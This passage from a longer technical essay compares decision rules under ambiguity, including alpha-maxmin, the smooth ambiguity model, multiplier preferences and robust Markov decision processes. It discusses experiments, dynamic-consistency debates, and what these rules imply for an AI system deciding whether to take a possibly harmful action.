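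Dembo and colleagues scored how closely each subject's choices fitted a theory. A score of 0.95 means that the contradictions disappear once every budget shrinks by 5%, so the subject wasted at most about 5% through inconsistency. Only 20 subjects perfectly fitted any stable ranking of the options, and none perfectly fitted expected utility. Most came fairly close to a stable ranking, with a median loss of under 4%.

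| Theory | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 28.6% |
| Alpha-maxmin | 39.6% |
| A single probability, without the rest of expected utility | 44.8% |
| Whichever of the last two fits the subject better | 50.0% |
| The whole class of multiple-prior theories | 68.2% |

Expected utility is a special case of every other theory in the table, so it could not have scored higher than they did. To test whether the other theories scored better only because they are more flexible, Dembo and colleagues simulated subjects who made random mistakes. Allowing multiple priors raised scores more for the real subjects than for the simulated ones. One real subject, who almost always bought equal amounts in the two unknown accounts, scored 0.66 under expected utility and 0.85 under alpha-maxmin.

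Alpha-maxmin described 66 subjects better than a single probability did, a single probability described 69 better, and the two tied for 19. The best-fitting *a* was typically just above one half, and it was below 0.65 for nearly all subjects. Values near 0 or 1 fitted worst on average.

Whether this is evidence that people aren't maxmin choosers depends on the set of models. The study's version of the rule allows every possible split between the two unknown accounts. A subject with *a* = 0.55 on that set makes the same choices as a pure maxmin subject who puts each unknown account's chance between 30% and about 37%. The data support mild aversion to ambiguity, but they can't show whether it comes from mild pessimism or a narrow range of models.

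### Why a machine need not copy them

Even an accurate measurement of *a* in humans would be weak evidence about how an AI system should choose. Dembo and colleagues aimed to describe human behaviour, and they warn against treating any one theory as a universal description. Their subjects also made mistakes that no designer would want an AI system to reproduce.

The value of *a* also doesn't transfer well between cases. In the experiment, *a* = 1/2 is neutral because it amounts to giving the two unknown accounts equal chances, which is reasonable when nothing distinguishes them. In the three-model example, the same value is very cautious. It amounts to putting the probability of harm at 15.5%, three times the weighted average, and the system refuses.

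People's attitudes to ambiguity also shift for reasons that have little to do with good judgment. Ghirardato and colleagues cite a study in which pedestrians in Berkeley would pay an average of about $41 for bets on the temperature in San Francisco, and $25 for similar bets on Istanbul. The bets covered both sides of the question in each city, so a belief that one city would be warmer can't explain the gap. Other experiments found that people may seek out ambiguity when they feel knowledgeable. A system that copied these attitudes would be bolder in familiar settings even when its estimates there were no more accurate.

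Human attitudes matter more directly when an AI system acts on people's behalf or puts them at risk, because those people may have a right to decide how cautious it should be. But how people divide tokens among three accounts is weak evidence of how much danger they would accept from a machine, particularly when the harm would fall on somebody else.

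## Weighting bad models more heavily: the smooth ambiguity model

An alpha-maxmin system uses only the most optimistic and the most pessimistic model. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) proposed a rule that uses every model and its weight but makes the bad models count for more. The rule is called the *smooth ambiguity model*, though it is a rule for choosing and doesn't describe how the world works.

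### The rule

The system first works out the expected utility of an action under each model. It then puts each of these numbers through an increasing function φ and averages the results with the model weights:

V(f) = Σ μᵢ × φ(EUᵢ(f))

Here μᵢ is the weight of model i, and EUᵢ(f) is the expected utility of f under that model. If φ is *concave*, its graph gets flatter as utility rises, so a drop in expected utility lowers the score by more than an equal gain would raise it. A model in which the action goes badly therefore lowers the score by more than its weight alone would.

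A concave φ can explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3. Suppose someone thinks a bet on black wins with probability 0 or 2/3 and gives the two equal weight. Both bets then have the same average chance of winning, but with a concave φ the person prefers red because its chance is the same under every model. For the same reason, they prefer the bet with a known 2/3 chance in Ellsberg's second pair.

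The working-paper version, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), derives the rule from three assumptions. First, the agent maximises expected utility when the odds are known, with some utility function u. Second, it also maximises expected utility when it bets on which model is right, possibly with a different utility function v. Its choices among these bets reveal the weight it gives each model. Third, the agent treats an ordinary act as a bet on the models that pays, under each model, the sure amount it would consider as good as the act if that model were true.

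The function φ turns u into v. It is concave when the agent dislikes uncertainty about which model is right more than it dislikes a lottery with known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues imagine a manager who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. The manager may consider this number much less reliable than a 20% chance in a lottery, and want to be more careful with it.

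### Belief and attitude

In this rule, the weights represent the agent's beliefs and the curvature of φ represents its aversion to ambiguity. Maxmin does not separate beliefs from ambiguity aversion. If φ is a straight line, the agent is ambiguity neutral and the rule reduces to ordinary averaging. If two agents have the same utilities and weights, one is more averse to ambiguity exactly when its φ is a concave function of the other's.

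Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate the separation with an investor who divides $1 between two assets. A dollar in the safe asset becomes $1.15. A dollar in the other becomes $2 or stays at $1. The chance of doubling is 1/4 under one model and 3/4 under another, and the investor gives the two models equal weight. With no aversion to ambiguity, the investor puts 13 cents in the safe asset. This rises to 34 cents when the coefficient of ambiguity aversion is 20, and to 68 cents when it is 200. The investor's beliefs and attitude to known risks stay the same throughout.

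### The exponential case

A convenient function is φ(x) = −exp(−tx), where a higher t means more aversion to ambiguity. With this function, adding the same amount to the utility of both options under every model never changes the choice between them. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that only straight lines and exponentials have this property. With a logarithm, for example, an agent prefers a utility of 0.18 under both of two equally weighted models to 0.1 under one and 0.3 under the other. Adding 50 to all of these utilities reverses its preference.

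The property doesn't cover a loss that occurs under only one model. The separate loss of 50 under the 1% model, which made the maxmin system act, also makes an exponential system with t = 0.1 act instead of refusing.

In the original three-model example, refusing scores −1 and acting scores

−(0.6 × exp(−9t) + 0.3 × exp(−5t) + 0.1 × exp(20t))

At t = 0.08 the three terms in the bracket are 0.292, 0.201 and 0.495. They add up to 0.988, so acting scores slightly better than refusing. The system stops acting when t passes about 0.082. By then the pessimistic model supplies half of the total, although it has only a tenth of the weight.

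These scores are easier to read as *sure equivalents*. An action's sure equivalent is the guaranteed utility that the system would find exactly as good as the action, here −(1/t) × ln(Σ μᵢ exp(−t EUᵢ)). Acting has a sure equivalent of 4.9 when t is close to 0. For large t it is about −20 + 2.3/t, which approaches the maxmin value of −20. If the 30% model had a weight of 0.001, the sure equivalent would be about −20 + 6.9/t, so a small weight slows the approach but doesn't prevent it. Klibanoff and colleagues prove in general that the rule approaches maxmin over all the models with positive weight as aversion to ambiguity grows without limit.

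### A worst case with a price

The exponential rule has an equivalent form that explains how it can lie between averaging and maxmin. Imagine an adversary who may replace the weights μ with any other weights ν, but has to compensate the system for the change. The sure equivalent of an action is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

minimum over ν of [Σ νᵢ EUᵢ + (1/t) × Σ νᵢ ln(νᵢ/μᵢ)]

The second sum is the *relative entropy* of ν from μ, a measure of how far apart they are. It is 0 when they are the same and positive otherwise. The penalty for changing the weights shrinks as t rises, so the adversary stays near the original weights when t is low and can put nearly all the weight on the worst model when t is high.

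The proof is short. Let Z be the sum Σ μᵢ exp(−t EUᵢ), and let νᵢ* be μᵢ exp(−t EUᵢ)/Z, the share of that sum that comes from model i. Taking logarithms gives

EUᵢ = −(1/t) × [ln(νᵢ*/μᵢ) + ln Z]

Substituting this into the bracket above leaves

−(1/t) × ln Z + (1/t) × Σ νᵢ ln(νᵢ/νᵢ*)

The first term is the sure equivalent and doesn't depend on ν. The second is the relative entropy of ν from ν*, divided by t, so the adversary does best by choosing ν = ν*, which makes this term 0.

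The table gives the adversary's choice in the three-model example, with rounded figures.

| t | New weight of the 30% model | Average with the new weights | Entropy price | Sure equivalent of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.10 | 4.90 | 0 | 4.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 4.10 | 0.41 | 4.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | −0.93 | 3.30 | 2.37 |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | −6.35 | 6.49 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | −10.02 | 8.50 | −1.53 |

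At t = 0.08 the system scores the action as if the 30% model had a weight of 0.50, then adds back a penalty for the change in weights. Leaving out the penalty and treating 0.50 as the system's real belief would be a mistake, because an ambiguity-neutral system with those weights would value acting at −6.35 and refuse, while the exponential system still acts.

Ordinary averaging can replace the rule if the weights are changed. Bäuerle and Rieder (2019) prove in *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* that, under some technical conditions, the best policy for an exponential agent is also a best policy for an ordinary Bayesian with a more pessimistic prior. They allow the agent to randomise. At t = 0.08, the best plan in the example is to act with a probability of about 0.55, which has a sure equivalent of 1.5. The matching prior gives the 30% model a weight of 0.27, and with that prior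 a neutral system is indifferent between acting and refusing.

The penalized worst case comes from the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who wanted policies that would still work if their model of the economy was somewhat wrong. An agent with their *multiplier preferences* starts from one reference model and considers all other probability distributions, penalizing each in proportion to its relative entropy from the reference. Strzalecki (2011) gives axioms for this rule in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*.

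The original rule changes the probabilities of outcomes, whereas Bäuerle and Rieder change only the weights of the models. The difference is large in the three-model example. If an adversary could change the probability of harm directly, starting from the average of 5.1%, the system would refuse once t passed about 0.013. It would also treat three conflicting models exactly like a single agreed model at 5.1%, so its caution would not depend on how much the models disagreed.

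Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, axiomatise a wider family called *variational preferences*. An agent with these preferences values an act at the minimum, over all probabilities P, of the act's expected utility under P plus a penalty c(P), which can take different forms. A relative entropy penalty gives multiplier preferences. Maxmin also belongs to the family, with a penalty that is 0 inside the plausible set and infinite outside it, as Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) explain in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*. According to Laeven and Stadje (2026), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, maxmin therefore treats every model in the set as equally plausible, while variational preferences can assign models different degrees of plausibility.

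### Units and stakes

The value t = 0.08 is meaningful only for a given unit of utility. If a designer switches to a unit a tenth as large, the benefit of 10 becomes 100 and the loss of 100 becomes 1,000, so the designer must divide t by 10 to keep the same behaviour. The investor's coefficient of 200 can't be compared directly with 0.08, because the utilities of $1 and $2 in that example differ by only about 0.12. Averaging and maxmin give the same choices in any unit.

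Real changes in the stakes matter too. For small t, the sure equivalent is roughly the average expected utility minus t/2 times its variance across the models. Shrinking an action to a tenth of its size divides its average by 10 and its variance by 100, so the system is closer to ambiguity-neutral for small actions. With t = 0.1, it refuses the original action but accepts the smaller version, which has a sure equivalent of 0.45, while a maxmin system refuses both.

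Trying an action on a small scale first is often sensible. But if the same model is right about ten small actions, their combined value is 9, 5 or −20, the same as the original action's. A system that judged them one at a time would accept all ten and end up with the risk it had refused. The designer would have to make sure the system evaluates related actions together.

### The weights

The rule also needs weights, and ambiguity may be the lack of any good basis for choosing them. Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, complains that the smooth model requires a distribution over the models and a function φ, while maxmin requires only the set of models. The weights strongly affect when the system stops acting. If the 30% model has a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the others stay in a 2-to-1 ratio, the system keeps acting until t reaches about 0.127.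 With a weight of 0.2, it stops when t reaches about 0.03.

The penalized worst case partly answers this objection, because the system also considers weights other than its own. Hansen and Miao (2018) note in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* that aversion to uncertainty about the prior can sometimes motivate a smooth ambiguity rule. The protection is limited, though, because the adversary's penalty grows as it moves away from the designer's weights, and the penalty for putting any weight on a model that started with none is infinite, however high t is.

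### Epstein's urns

Epstein's main objection concerns the separation of belief from attitude. Epstein's thought experiment uses two urns. The first holds three balls, one labelled r and two labelled b or g in an unknown mixture. Someone draws a ball from it, and the label determines the contents of the second urn, which also holds three balls. One is always red. The other two are one blue and one green if the label is r, both blue if b, and both green if g.

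A person who dislikes ambiguity would presumably show Ellsberg's pattern for both urns, preferring a bet on red to a bet on blue and a bet on r to a bet on b. But each label corresponds to one model of the second urn, so a bet on a label is a bet on which model is right. The rule assumes that people make such bets by ordinary expected utility, so it allows Ellsberg's pattern for colours but not for labels. Epstein thinks that any difference should go the other way, because people know less about the labels. The set-up guarantees blue a chance of at least 1/9 but sets no minimum for b.

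In a variation, the first urn contains 90 balls, 30 of them labelled r. Some people also learn that there are at least 20 balls with each of the other labels. This makes the urn less ambiguous, so they should value a bet on blue more. But b and g are still equally attractive, and r is worth as much as before, so the weights on the three models are one third each with or without the extra information. Only a change in φ can explain why the bet on blue is worth more, and φ was supposed to be the person's stable attitude. Epstein concludes that measuring φ in one setting does not justify using it in another.

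Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein picked the wrong models. People don't know how many b and g balls the first urn contains, so each possible composition of that urn should be a model, and a state should specify both draws. A bet on a label is then an ordinary act. With these models the rule produces Ellsberg's pattern for both urns, and more strongly for the labels. The extra information rules out the extreme compositions, which changes the weights but not φ.

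Epstein had expected this answer and objected that the assumption about bets on models would never fail a test if its defenders could redescribe the states. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that the states should cover all the information people have, which an experimenter can settle before seeing any results. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, avoid part of the dispute by deriving the rule from preferences over ordinary acts alone. In a special case they study, the decision maker believes that data could reveal the true model.

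The reply rescues the rule, but it shows that the result depends heavily on what a designer counts as a model. Suppose the designer is unsure whether the 30% model should have a weight of 0.05 or 0.15, and treats these two possibilities as the models. Each is a mixture of the original three, and they give harm probabilities of 3.7% and 6.5%. At t = 0.08, acting has a sure equivalent of 4.8 instead of 0.15, although the average probability of harm is still 5.1%. Most of the disagreement among the original models is now within the two mixtures, where the rule does not penalise it.

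A designer can also make the opposite mistake of treating known risk as ambiguity. Suppose a system deletes files of three types, and long records show that the types make up 60%, 30% and 10% of files. If the system can't tell which type a file is, it faces only risk, and listing the types as three models would make it too cautious. Epstein raises a similar worry about a person who learns that the weights are objectively correct but still applies a concave φ, and so mishandles a lottery with known odds. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that complete information about the first urn leaves a single model with a weight of 1, so the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. Well-tested frequencies therefore belong inside a model, and only doubtful probabilities should appear as weights.

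### What a harm estimator gains

A system that has made these choices can take account of evidence that maxmin ignores. In one of Klibanoff and colleagues' examples, one act has expected utilities of 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.4 under four models, and a second act has 1.6, 1.6, 3.4 and 3.4. Maxmin and alpha-maxmin rank the acts equally because their lowest and highest values are the same. With equal weights, the averages are the same too, so an ambiguity-neutral agent is indifferent. A smooth rule with a strictly concave φ ranks the first act higher because its value depends less on which model is right.

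The system can also become less cautious as evidence comes in. With t = 0.2, it refuses the action in the three-model example, but it would act after observing seven similar, independent actions that do no harm, while a maxmin system would still refuse. Planning ahead for such changes is harder, because new information can reverse the system's ranking of its plans.

The smooth model also differs from maxmin when a system can spread its exposure over several independent uncertainties. Suppose two patches are available for a large group of servers. Installed on all of them, either patch is worth 10 if it works well and −4 if it doesn't. The two possibilities have equal weight, and whether one patch works is independent of whether the other does. Installing each patch on half the servers is worth 10, 3 or −4, depending on whether both, one or neither work well. The worst case is −4 with or without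 splitting, so maxmin gives splitting no advantage and ranks installing nothing above both options. Under the smooth model with t = 0.1, the sure equivalent is 0.7 for a single patch and 1.8 for the split.

Epstein disagrees with Klibanoff and colleagues about whether this is a virtue. Epstein's second thought experiment uses two urns with independently chosen contents, and Epstein suggests that tossing a coin to choose between bets on them offers no hedge. Klibanoff and colleagues compare the coin toss to diversifying across independent risks, and cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found a link between aversion to ambiguity and a preference for mixing bets in this way. For a system responsible for possible harm, the case for spreading exposure is strong if the uncertainties are independent. If both patches share a hidden fault, the split protects against much less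 than calculated.

Bariletto and colleagues used a smooth ambiguity rule to train prediction models and reported good accuracy and stability in simulations and on real data. Their experiments measured prediction error, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the rule would keep an AI system from doing harm.

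## Repeated decisions, new information and the worst case

An AI system usually makes a series of decisions, learning as it goes, and it can often choose to look for more information before acting. This is a problem for rules that penalise disagreement among models, because a system that follows one may drop a plan after learning something it had fully allowed for when it made the plan.

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that this makes aversion to ambiguity a mistake rather than a reasonable taste. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after hearing its implications explained, without learning any new facts. Some of Ellsberg's colleagues stood by their choices after such an explanation, but they had considered only single bets.

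### A reversal on the urn

Suppose a maxmin agent faces Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in unknown proportion. The agent has a ticket that pays 100 if the ball drawn is yellow, and it may add a free bet that pays 100 on either red or black. It adds black, because it then wins on black or yellow, with a worst-case chance of 2/3, whereas adding red would make it win on red or yellow, with a worst-case chance of 1/3.

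Suppose the agent learns whether the ball is yellow before it adds the bet. If the ball is yellow, the extra bet makes no difference. If it is not yellow, the agent updates every prior by Bayes' rule. With no black balls in the urn, the ball must be red. With 60 black balls, it is red with probability 30/90. The chance of red therefore lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3.

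| When the agent adds its bet | Worst-case value if it adds black | Worst-case value if it adds red |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| After hearing that the ball is not yellow | 0 | 33.3 |

The agent now prefers red. Black was attractive at first as a hedge for the yellow ticket, because fewer black balls meant more yellow ones. The news removes the hedge. An averaging agent would not change its mind, because it prefers black to red if it expects more than 30 black balls, both before and after the news.

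The reversal can cost the agent money. Suppose it starts with "red or yellow", and someone offers, for a fee of 1, to let it swap red for black after it hears whether the ball is yellow. A naive agent pays because it plans to swap. If it then hears that the ball is not yellow, it keeps red. It ends up with its original bet, minus the fee, whatever the colour of the ball.

A more sophisticated agent foresees that it will end up with "red or yellow", worth 33.3, if it hears the news, and "black or yellow", worth 66.7, if it doesn't. It would therefore pay up to 33.3 not to be told. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this agent to a statistician who chooses not to look at some of the available data.

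The same numbers could apply to an AI system repairing a server. The fault is in part R with probability 1/3, and otherwise in part B or part Y, with unknown odds. A technician is already replacing Y, and the system has time to replace one other part. It plans to replace B, which makes the chance of a successful repair 2/3. A free diagnostic could show whether the fault is in Y, but if it ruled out Y, the system would replace R instead. The system would therefore pay money to avoid the diagnostic, which is worrying in a system whose job is to estimate harm.

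### Money already spent

The agent could avoid the reversal by sticking to its original plan whatever it hears. Al-Najjar and Weinstein reply that it would then let past spending affect its choices. Suppose the agent doesn't start with the yellow ticket but can buy one before it hears whether the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, it will then bet on red or black. Without the ticket, its best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 33.3. If it buys the ticket, its best plan is to bet on black, which is worth 66.7 minus the ticket's price.

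At a price of 30, the agent buys the ticket and bets on black once it learns that the ball is not yellow. At a price of 40, it doesn't buy the ticket, and it bets on red after learning the same thing. By then the ticket is worthless, and the agent faces the same two bets in both cases. Economics teachers train students to ignore costs they can't recover, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational agent should find this embarrassing.

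Siniscalchi points out in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the price only determines whether the agent has the ticket. An agent that received the ticket as a gift would also bet on black, because the later bet depends on the prize it would have won on yellow. But this does little to justify the behaviour, since a prize the agent can no longer win is as irrelevant as money it has already spent.

Hanany and Klibanoff worked out how an agent could update its beliefs so that it always keeps to its plan. After hearing that the ball is not yellow, the agent with the ticket would discard every prior that makes it want to switch, which here means every urn with fewer than 15 black balls. The agent without the ticket would keep those priors, so the two agents would hold different beliefs about the same urn on the same evidence. Siniscalchi dislikes this too, because ambiguity is supposed to depend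 on the information an agent has, and here it depends on prizes the agent can't win.

### When somebody else sets the odds

If aversion to ambiguity is a mistake, it is a common one, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make it by applying a good habit in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, so it is sensible to avoid bets with unknown odds. They cite an experiment by Halevy in which 96% of the subjects who could correctly combine the probabilities of a two-stage lottery were indifferent to ambiguity, while 95% of those who could not were averse to it.

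Siniscalchi doubts that so many people, across countries and age groups, are all misapplying a habit, and mentions experiments that tried to control for it. Whether or not that doubt is justified, the argument separates two reasons for caution that a designer might confuse, the presence of an attacker and an aversion to ambiguity. If an attacker can choose the conditions under which an AI system acts, the system should plan for bad ones even if it has no aversion to ambiguity. An accidental server fault doesn't give it the same reason, because nobody chooses the fault to do the most damage.

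### Enlarging the set

An agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out its original plan at later stages. Epstein and Schneider (2003) proved that an agent that uses maxmin at every stage is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is *rectangular* and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if, for any priors P and Q in it, it also contains the prior that takes the probability of each piece of news from P and the probabilities given that news from Q.

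The set of priors for Ellsberg's urn is not rectangular when the news is whether the ball is yellow. If the urn has 60 black balls, the ball is certain not to be yellow. If it has no black balls, a ball that isn't yellow is certain to be red. Combining these two probabilities gives a prior under which the ball is certain to be red, although the agent knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are red. Another combination makes the probability of red 1/9, as if only 10 balls were red.

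A designer can make the set rectangular by adding all these combinations. "Red or yellow" is still worth 33.3 in the worst case, but "black or yellow" falls from 66.7 to 0. The agent adds red both before and after the news, so it has no reason to avoid hearing it. But the larger set makes the agent far more pessimistic than its evidence warrants. It gives a value of 0 to a bet that it knows has a 2/3 chance of winning, and it no longer makes the second of the usual choices in Ellsberg's experiment.

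Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If it will learn only whether the ball is red, the original set is rectangular, because every prior gives red a probability of 1/3. The designer therefore has to know in advance what the system will learn, and when. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should cover all kinds of information, including the kinds that cause problems. Their objection matters for an AI system that chooses its own tests, because its designer can't easily list them all beforehand.

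### Planning around the reversal

According to Siniscalchi, a theory cannot fully meet three goals at once: allowing for any attitude to ambiguity, having agents consider only what can still happen, and having them carry out their plans (dynamic consistency). It can meet any two in full, or all three in part. Epstein and Schneider restrict the attitudes, Hanany and Klibanoff let past possibilities count, and Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. Siniscalchi's agent then behaves like the sophisticated one above and chooses the best plan that it will actually follow.

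Siniscalchi denies that such an agent dislikes information. An agent that refuses the news learns less, but it can also be sure of carrying out its plan. If it could commit to any plan, it could always commit to one that ignores the news, so the news could never make it worse off.

A variant of the urn bet separates the two effects. Suppose the agent has no ticket and must choose between "red or yellow" and black alone. Without news of whether the ball is yellow, it takes "red or yellow", worth 33.3. If it could commit to a plan, it would ask for the news, then claim the prize for yellow if the ball is yellow and bet on black otherwise. That plan is worth 66.7, so the news adds 33.3. If it can't commit, it knows that it will bet on red after hearing that the ball is not yellow, so it ends up with 33.3 again and the news adds nothing.

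Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipated an appeal to commitment. They think it reasonable for smokers to throw away their cigarettes, since smokers can't reason away a craving, but an agent could simply change how it handles uncertainty. Siniscalchi replies that people who have reflected on their preferences and kept them have no reason to be embarrassed. That may be an adequate answer for a person with stable tastes. But a designer has no such tastes to respect and is free to choose another rule, so having a consistent reason for skipping the diagnostic is a weak defense of the system. The designer could also build in the commitment, but the system would then base later choices on prizes it can no longer win.

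### Two other replies

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees that the usual theories don't justify Ellsberg's choices but thinks ambiguity still calls for departing from expected utility. Nehring starts from Bewley's unanimity rule, which ranks one bet above another only when every prior does. The priors disagree about "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" before the news, and about red and black after it, so the rule ranks neither pair and the news can't reverse a ranking.

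The agent still has to choose between unranked acts, and Nehring wants it to avoid choosing arbitrarily. He illustrates this with a version of Pascal's wager that has more than 20 rival gods. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 if none does. A religious life is worth 9 if its own god exists, −11 if a different one does and −1 if none does. Nothing favours one faith over another, so choosing a faith means picking one at random. A random pick is worth less than a secular life whether or not a god exists, so the agent should live a secular life. The argument would not apply if only one faith were available.

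Nehring's agent therefore gives up a principle that many people consider basic to rationality, namely that the choice between two options should not depend on which others are available. Nehring offers one complete rule of this kind but expects it to prove too simple. Under this rule, the agent tosses a fair coin between any two unranked acts when they are the only options. In the three-model example, acting is better than refusing on some models and worse on others, so the system would act half the time. This treats the models equally, but it is an odd policy for preventing harm.

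Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, responds that many of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's arguments don't apply to newer theories, and that Ellsberg's urns are a poor illustration of why ambiguity aversion is appealing. Mukerji also defends the theories as explanations of economic behaviour, but this has little bearing on how an AI system should choose.

A newer rule can still produce the reversal. Suppose the urn holds either 60 black balls or 60 yellow ones, with equal weights, and the agent uses the exponential smooth rule with t = 0.05. Before the news, the sure equivalent is 66.7 for "black or yellow" and 46.5 for "red or yellow". After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the urn with black balls to 3/4. Red is then worth 38.9 and black 25.7, so this agent also reverses its preference. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko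 (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, found that a condition similar to rectangularity determines when the smooth rule can be dynamically consistent while ignoring what can no longer happen.

### Robust Markov decision processes

These problems multiply when a system has to plan hundreds of steps ahead. The standard description of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. The system is in one of several states, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state, with probabilities P that depend only on the current state and the action. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* specifies what the system does in each situation, and the policy's *return* is the expected sum of discounted rewards.

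Comparing every policy would take far too long. *Dynamic programming* instead gives each state s a value V(s), which satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maximum over actions a of Σ P(s′ given s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. A computer can start with rough values and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle. The best action then depends only on the current state, so the system doesn't need to remember how it got there.

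In a *robust Markov decision process*, the designer has a set of possible transition probabilities, and the system maximises its return under the worst of them. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) cites 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui as early work on these problems. The Bellman equation gains a step in which the planner finds, for each way of choosing an action, the transition probabilities that give the lowest value. The planner then picks the way of choosing whose lowest value is highest.

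For this to work, the planner must be able to look for the worst case in each state separately. The set must therefore be rectangular in a related sense, containing every combination of the possibilities for different states. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and each of ten models assigns a 30% chance of harm to a different step and 1% to each of the others. Under any one of these models, the chance of harm somewhere in the plan is about 36%. The completed set also contains a model that nobody proposed, in which every step has a 30% chance of harm. The planner acts on that model because it gives the highest overall chance of harm, about 97%.

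### One fixed model or a new one each time

The plan also depends on whether the world follows one fixed model, which the system doesn't know, or draws a new model at random at every step. Suppose a service earns 1 for each day it runs, until harm shuts it down for good. The daily chance of harm is 1%, 5% or 30%, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as before, and γ is 0.9. If the chance is p every day, the service is worth 1/(1 − 0.9 × (1 − p)).

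| Rule | One fixed model | New model each day |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| Average | 7.84 | 6.85 |
| Best case | 9.17 | 9.17 |

The worst case is the same in both columns because the worst possible sequence of new draws is the 30% model every day. The average depends on which description is right. If a new model is drawn each day, the service's average probability of surviving each day is 0.949. The Bellman equation is then V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.949 × V, so V = 6.85.

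If the model is fixed, the correct average is 7.84, but substituting this into the right-hand side of the equation gives 7.70. The two numbers differ because the equation leaves out what the system learns from a day without harm. After one such day, the weight of the 1% model rises from 0.600 to 0.626 and the weight of the 30% model falls from 0.100 to 0.074. With these new weights the service is worth 8.01, and 1 + 0.9 × 0.949 × 8.01 is 7.84. A system that keeps track of its weights can therefore still plan step by step, but it needs a value for every combination of state and weights.

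### Which rules fit the equation

Benyamine and colleagues asked which rules allow dynamic programming without this extra memory. A policy's return depends on the model, so uncertainty about the model produces a probability distribution over returns, and a rule turns that distribution into a score. Their main theorem covers every rule whose score depends only on the distribution, never falls when the return rises under every model, and is not the same for every distribution. They require the Bellman equation to hold in all finite, discounted problems in which the set of models is convex and the uncertainty about each state is independent of the uncertainty about the others.

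Only the worst case and the best case satisfy the equation when one unknown model stays fixed, but the average also satisfies it when there is a new model at each step. These results are the same whether the equation has to hold for every fixed policy or only for the best one.

The theorem therefore excludes alpha-maxmin (unless *a* is 0 or 1) and the exponential smooth rule, which researchers in this area call the entropic risk measure. It also excludes two rules common in finance, which score a policy by a low percentile of its returns or by the average of its worst few per cent of returns.

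In the proof, Benyamine and colleagues first use a simple decision process to show that a suitable rule must scale with the stakes, so that halving every return halves the score. The exponential smooth rule fails this requirement because it becomes less cautious as the stakes shrink. Discounting shrinks later rewards, so the rule would treat the same gamble differently depending on when it occurs. The score for the sum of two independent returns must also equal the sum of their scores, which rules out averaging the worst few per cent of returns.

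An existing theorem by Mu and colleagues shows that every rule meeting the second requirement is a mixture of exponential rules, whose degrees of caution range from extreme pessimism to extreme optimism. The scaling requirement removes everything from the mixture except the worst case, the average and the best case. Finally, a rule can't mix these three either, because the score for a product of two independent non-negative quantities must equal the product of their scores. Suppose two independent quantities both range from 1 to 3, and alpha-maxmin gives equal weight to the extremes. Each quantity scores 2, so their product should score 4, but it ranges from 1 to 9 and scores 5.

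### Does the theorem favour the worst case?

Satisfying the equation is no evidence of good judgment about harm, because a planner that always assumes its most optimistic model is right also satisfies it. Maxmin, which assumes the worst case, therefore gains no support from being the only cautious rule that satisfies the equation.

Benyamine and colleagues prove a second theorem, which replaces the condition about rising returns with a form of continuity. Under this condition, a small change in the distribution should change the score only slightly. The worst case fails this condition because a model with a tiny weight can determine the whole score. Under the second theorem, no rule works with a fixed model, and only the average works with new draws. A designer who thinks very improbable models should have little influence therefore has a reason to reject the worst case, even though it makes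 planning easier.

Averaging can be consistent even though the average fails the test. A Bayesian agent that updates its weights still prefers to carry out its original plan, as the service example illustrates. It fails only because the test doesn't let it remember its weights. Benyamine and colleagues mention several ways around their result, including adding information to the states, applying a risk measure afresh at each step, and improving a policy directly by gradient methods. They warn that rules applied step by step are harder to interpret, and that direct methods may work poorly if the best policy depends on the past.

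Worst-case planning still has practical advantages. Finding the policy with the best average result under a fixed unknown model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Robust problems can be solved efficiently if the set of possible models is a suitable one. An exact worst-case plan may therefore be better than a poor approximation to the best average plan. The designer also doesn't need to decide whether the true model is fixed or changing, because the same worst-case policy is best in both cases.

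That policy is best in both cases because it doesn't use experience. In a given state, the robust planner does the same thing however many days have passed without harm. Even if a designer had the system narrow its set as evidence came in, a planner that treated the set as permanent at each stage would ignore what it will learn later, so it would not favor an action for being informative.

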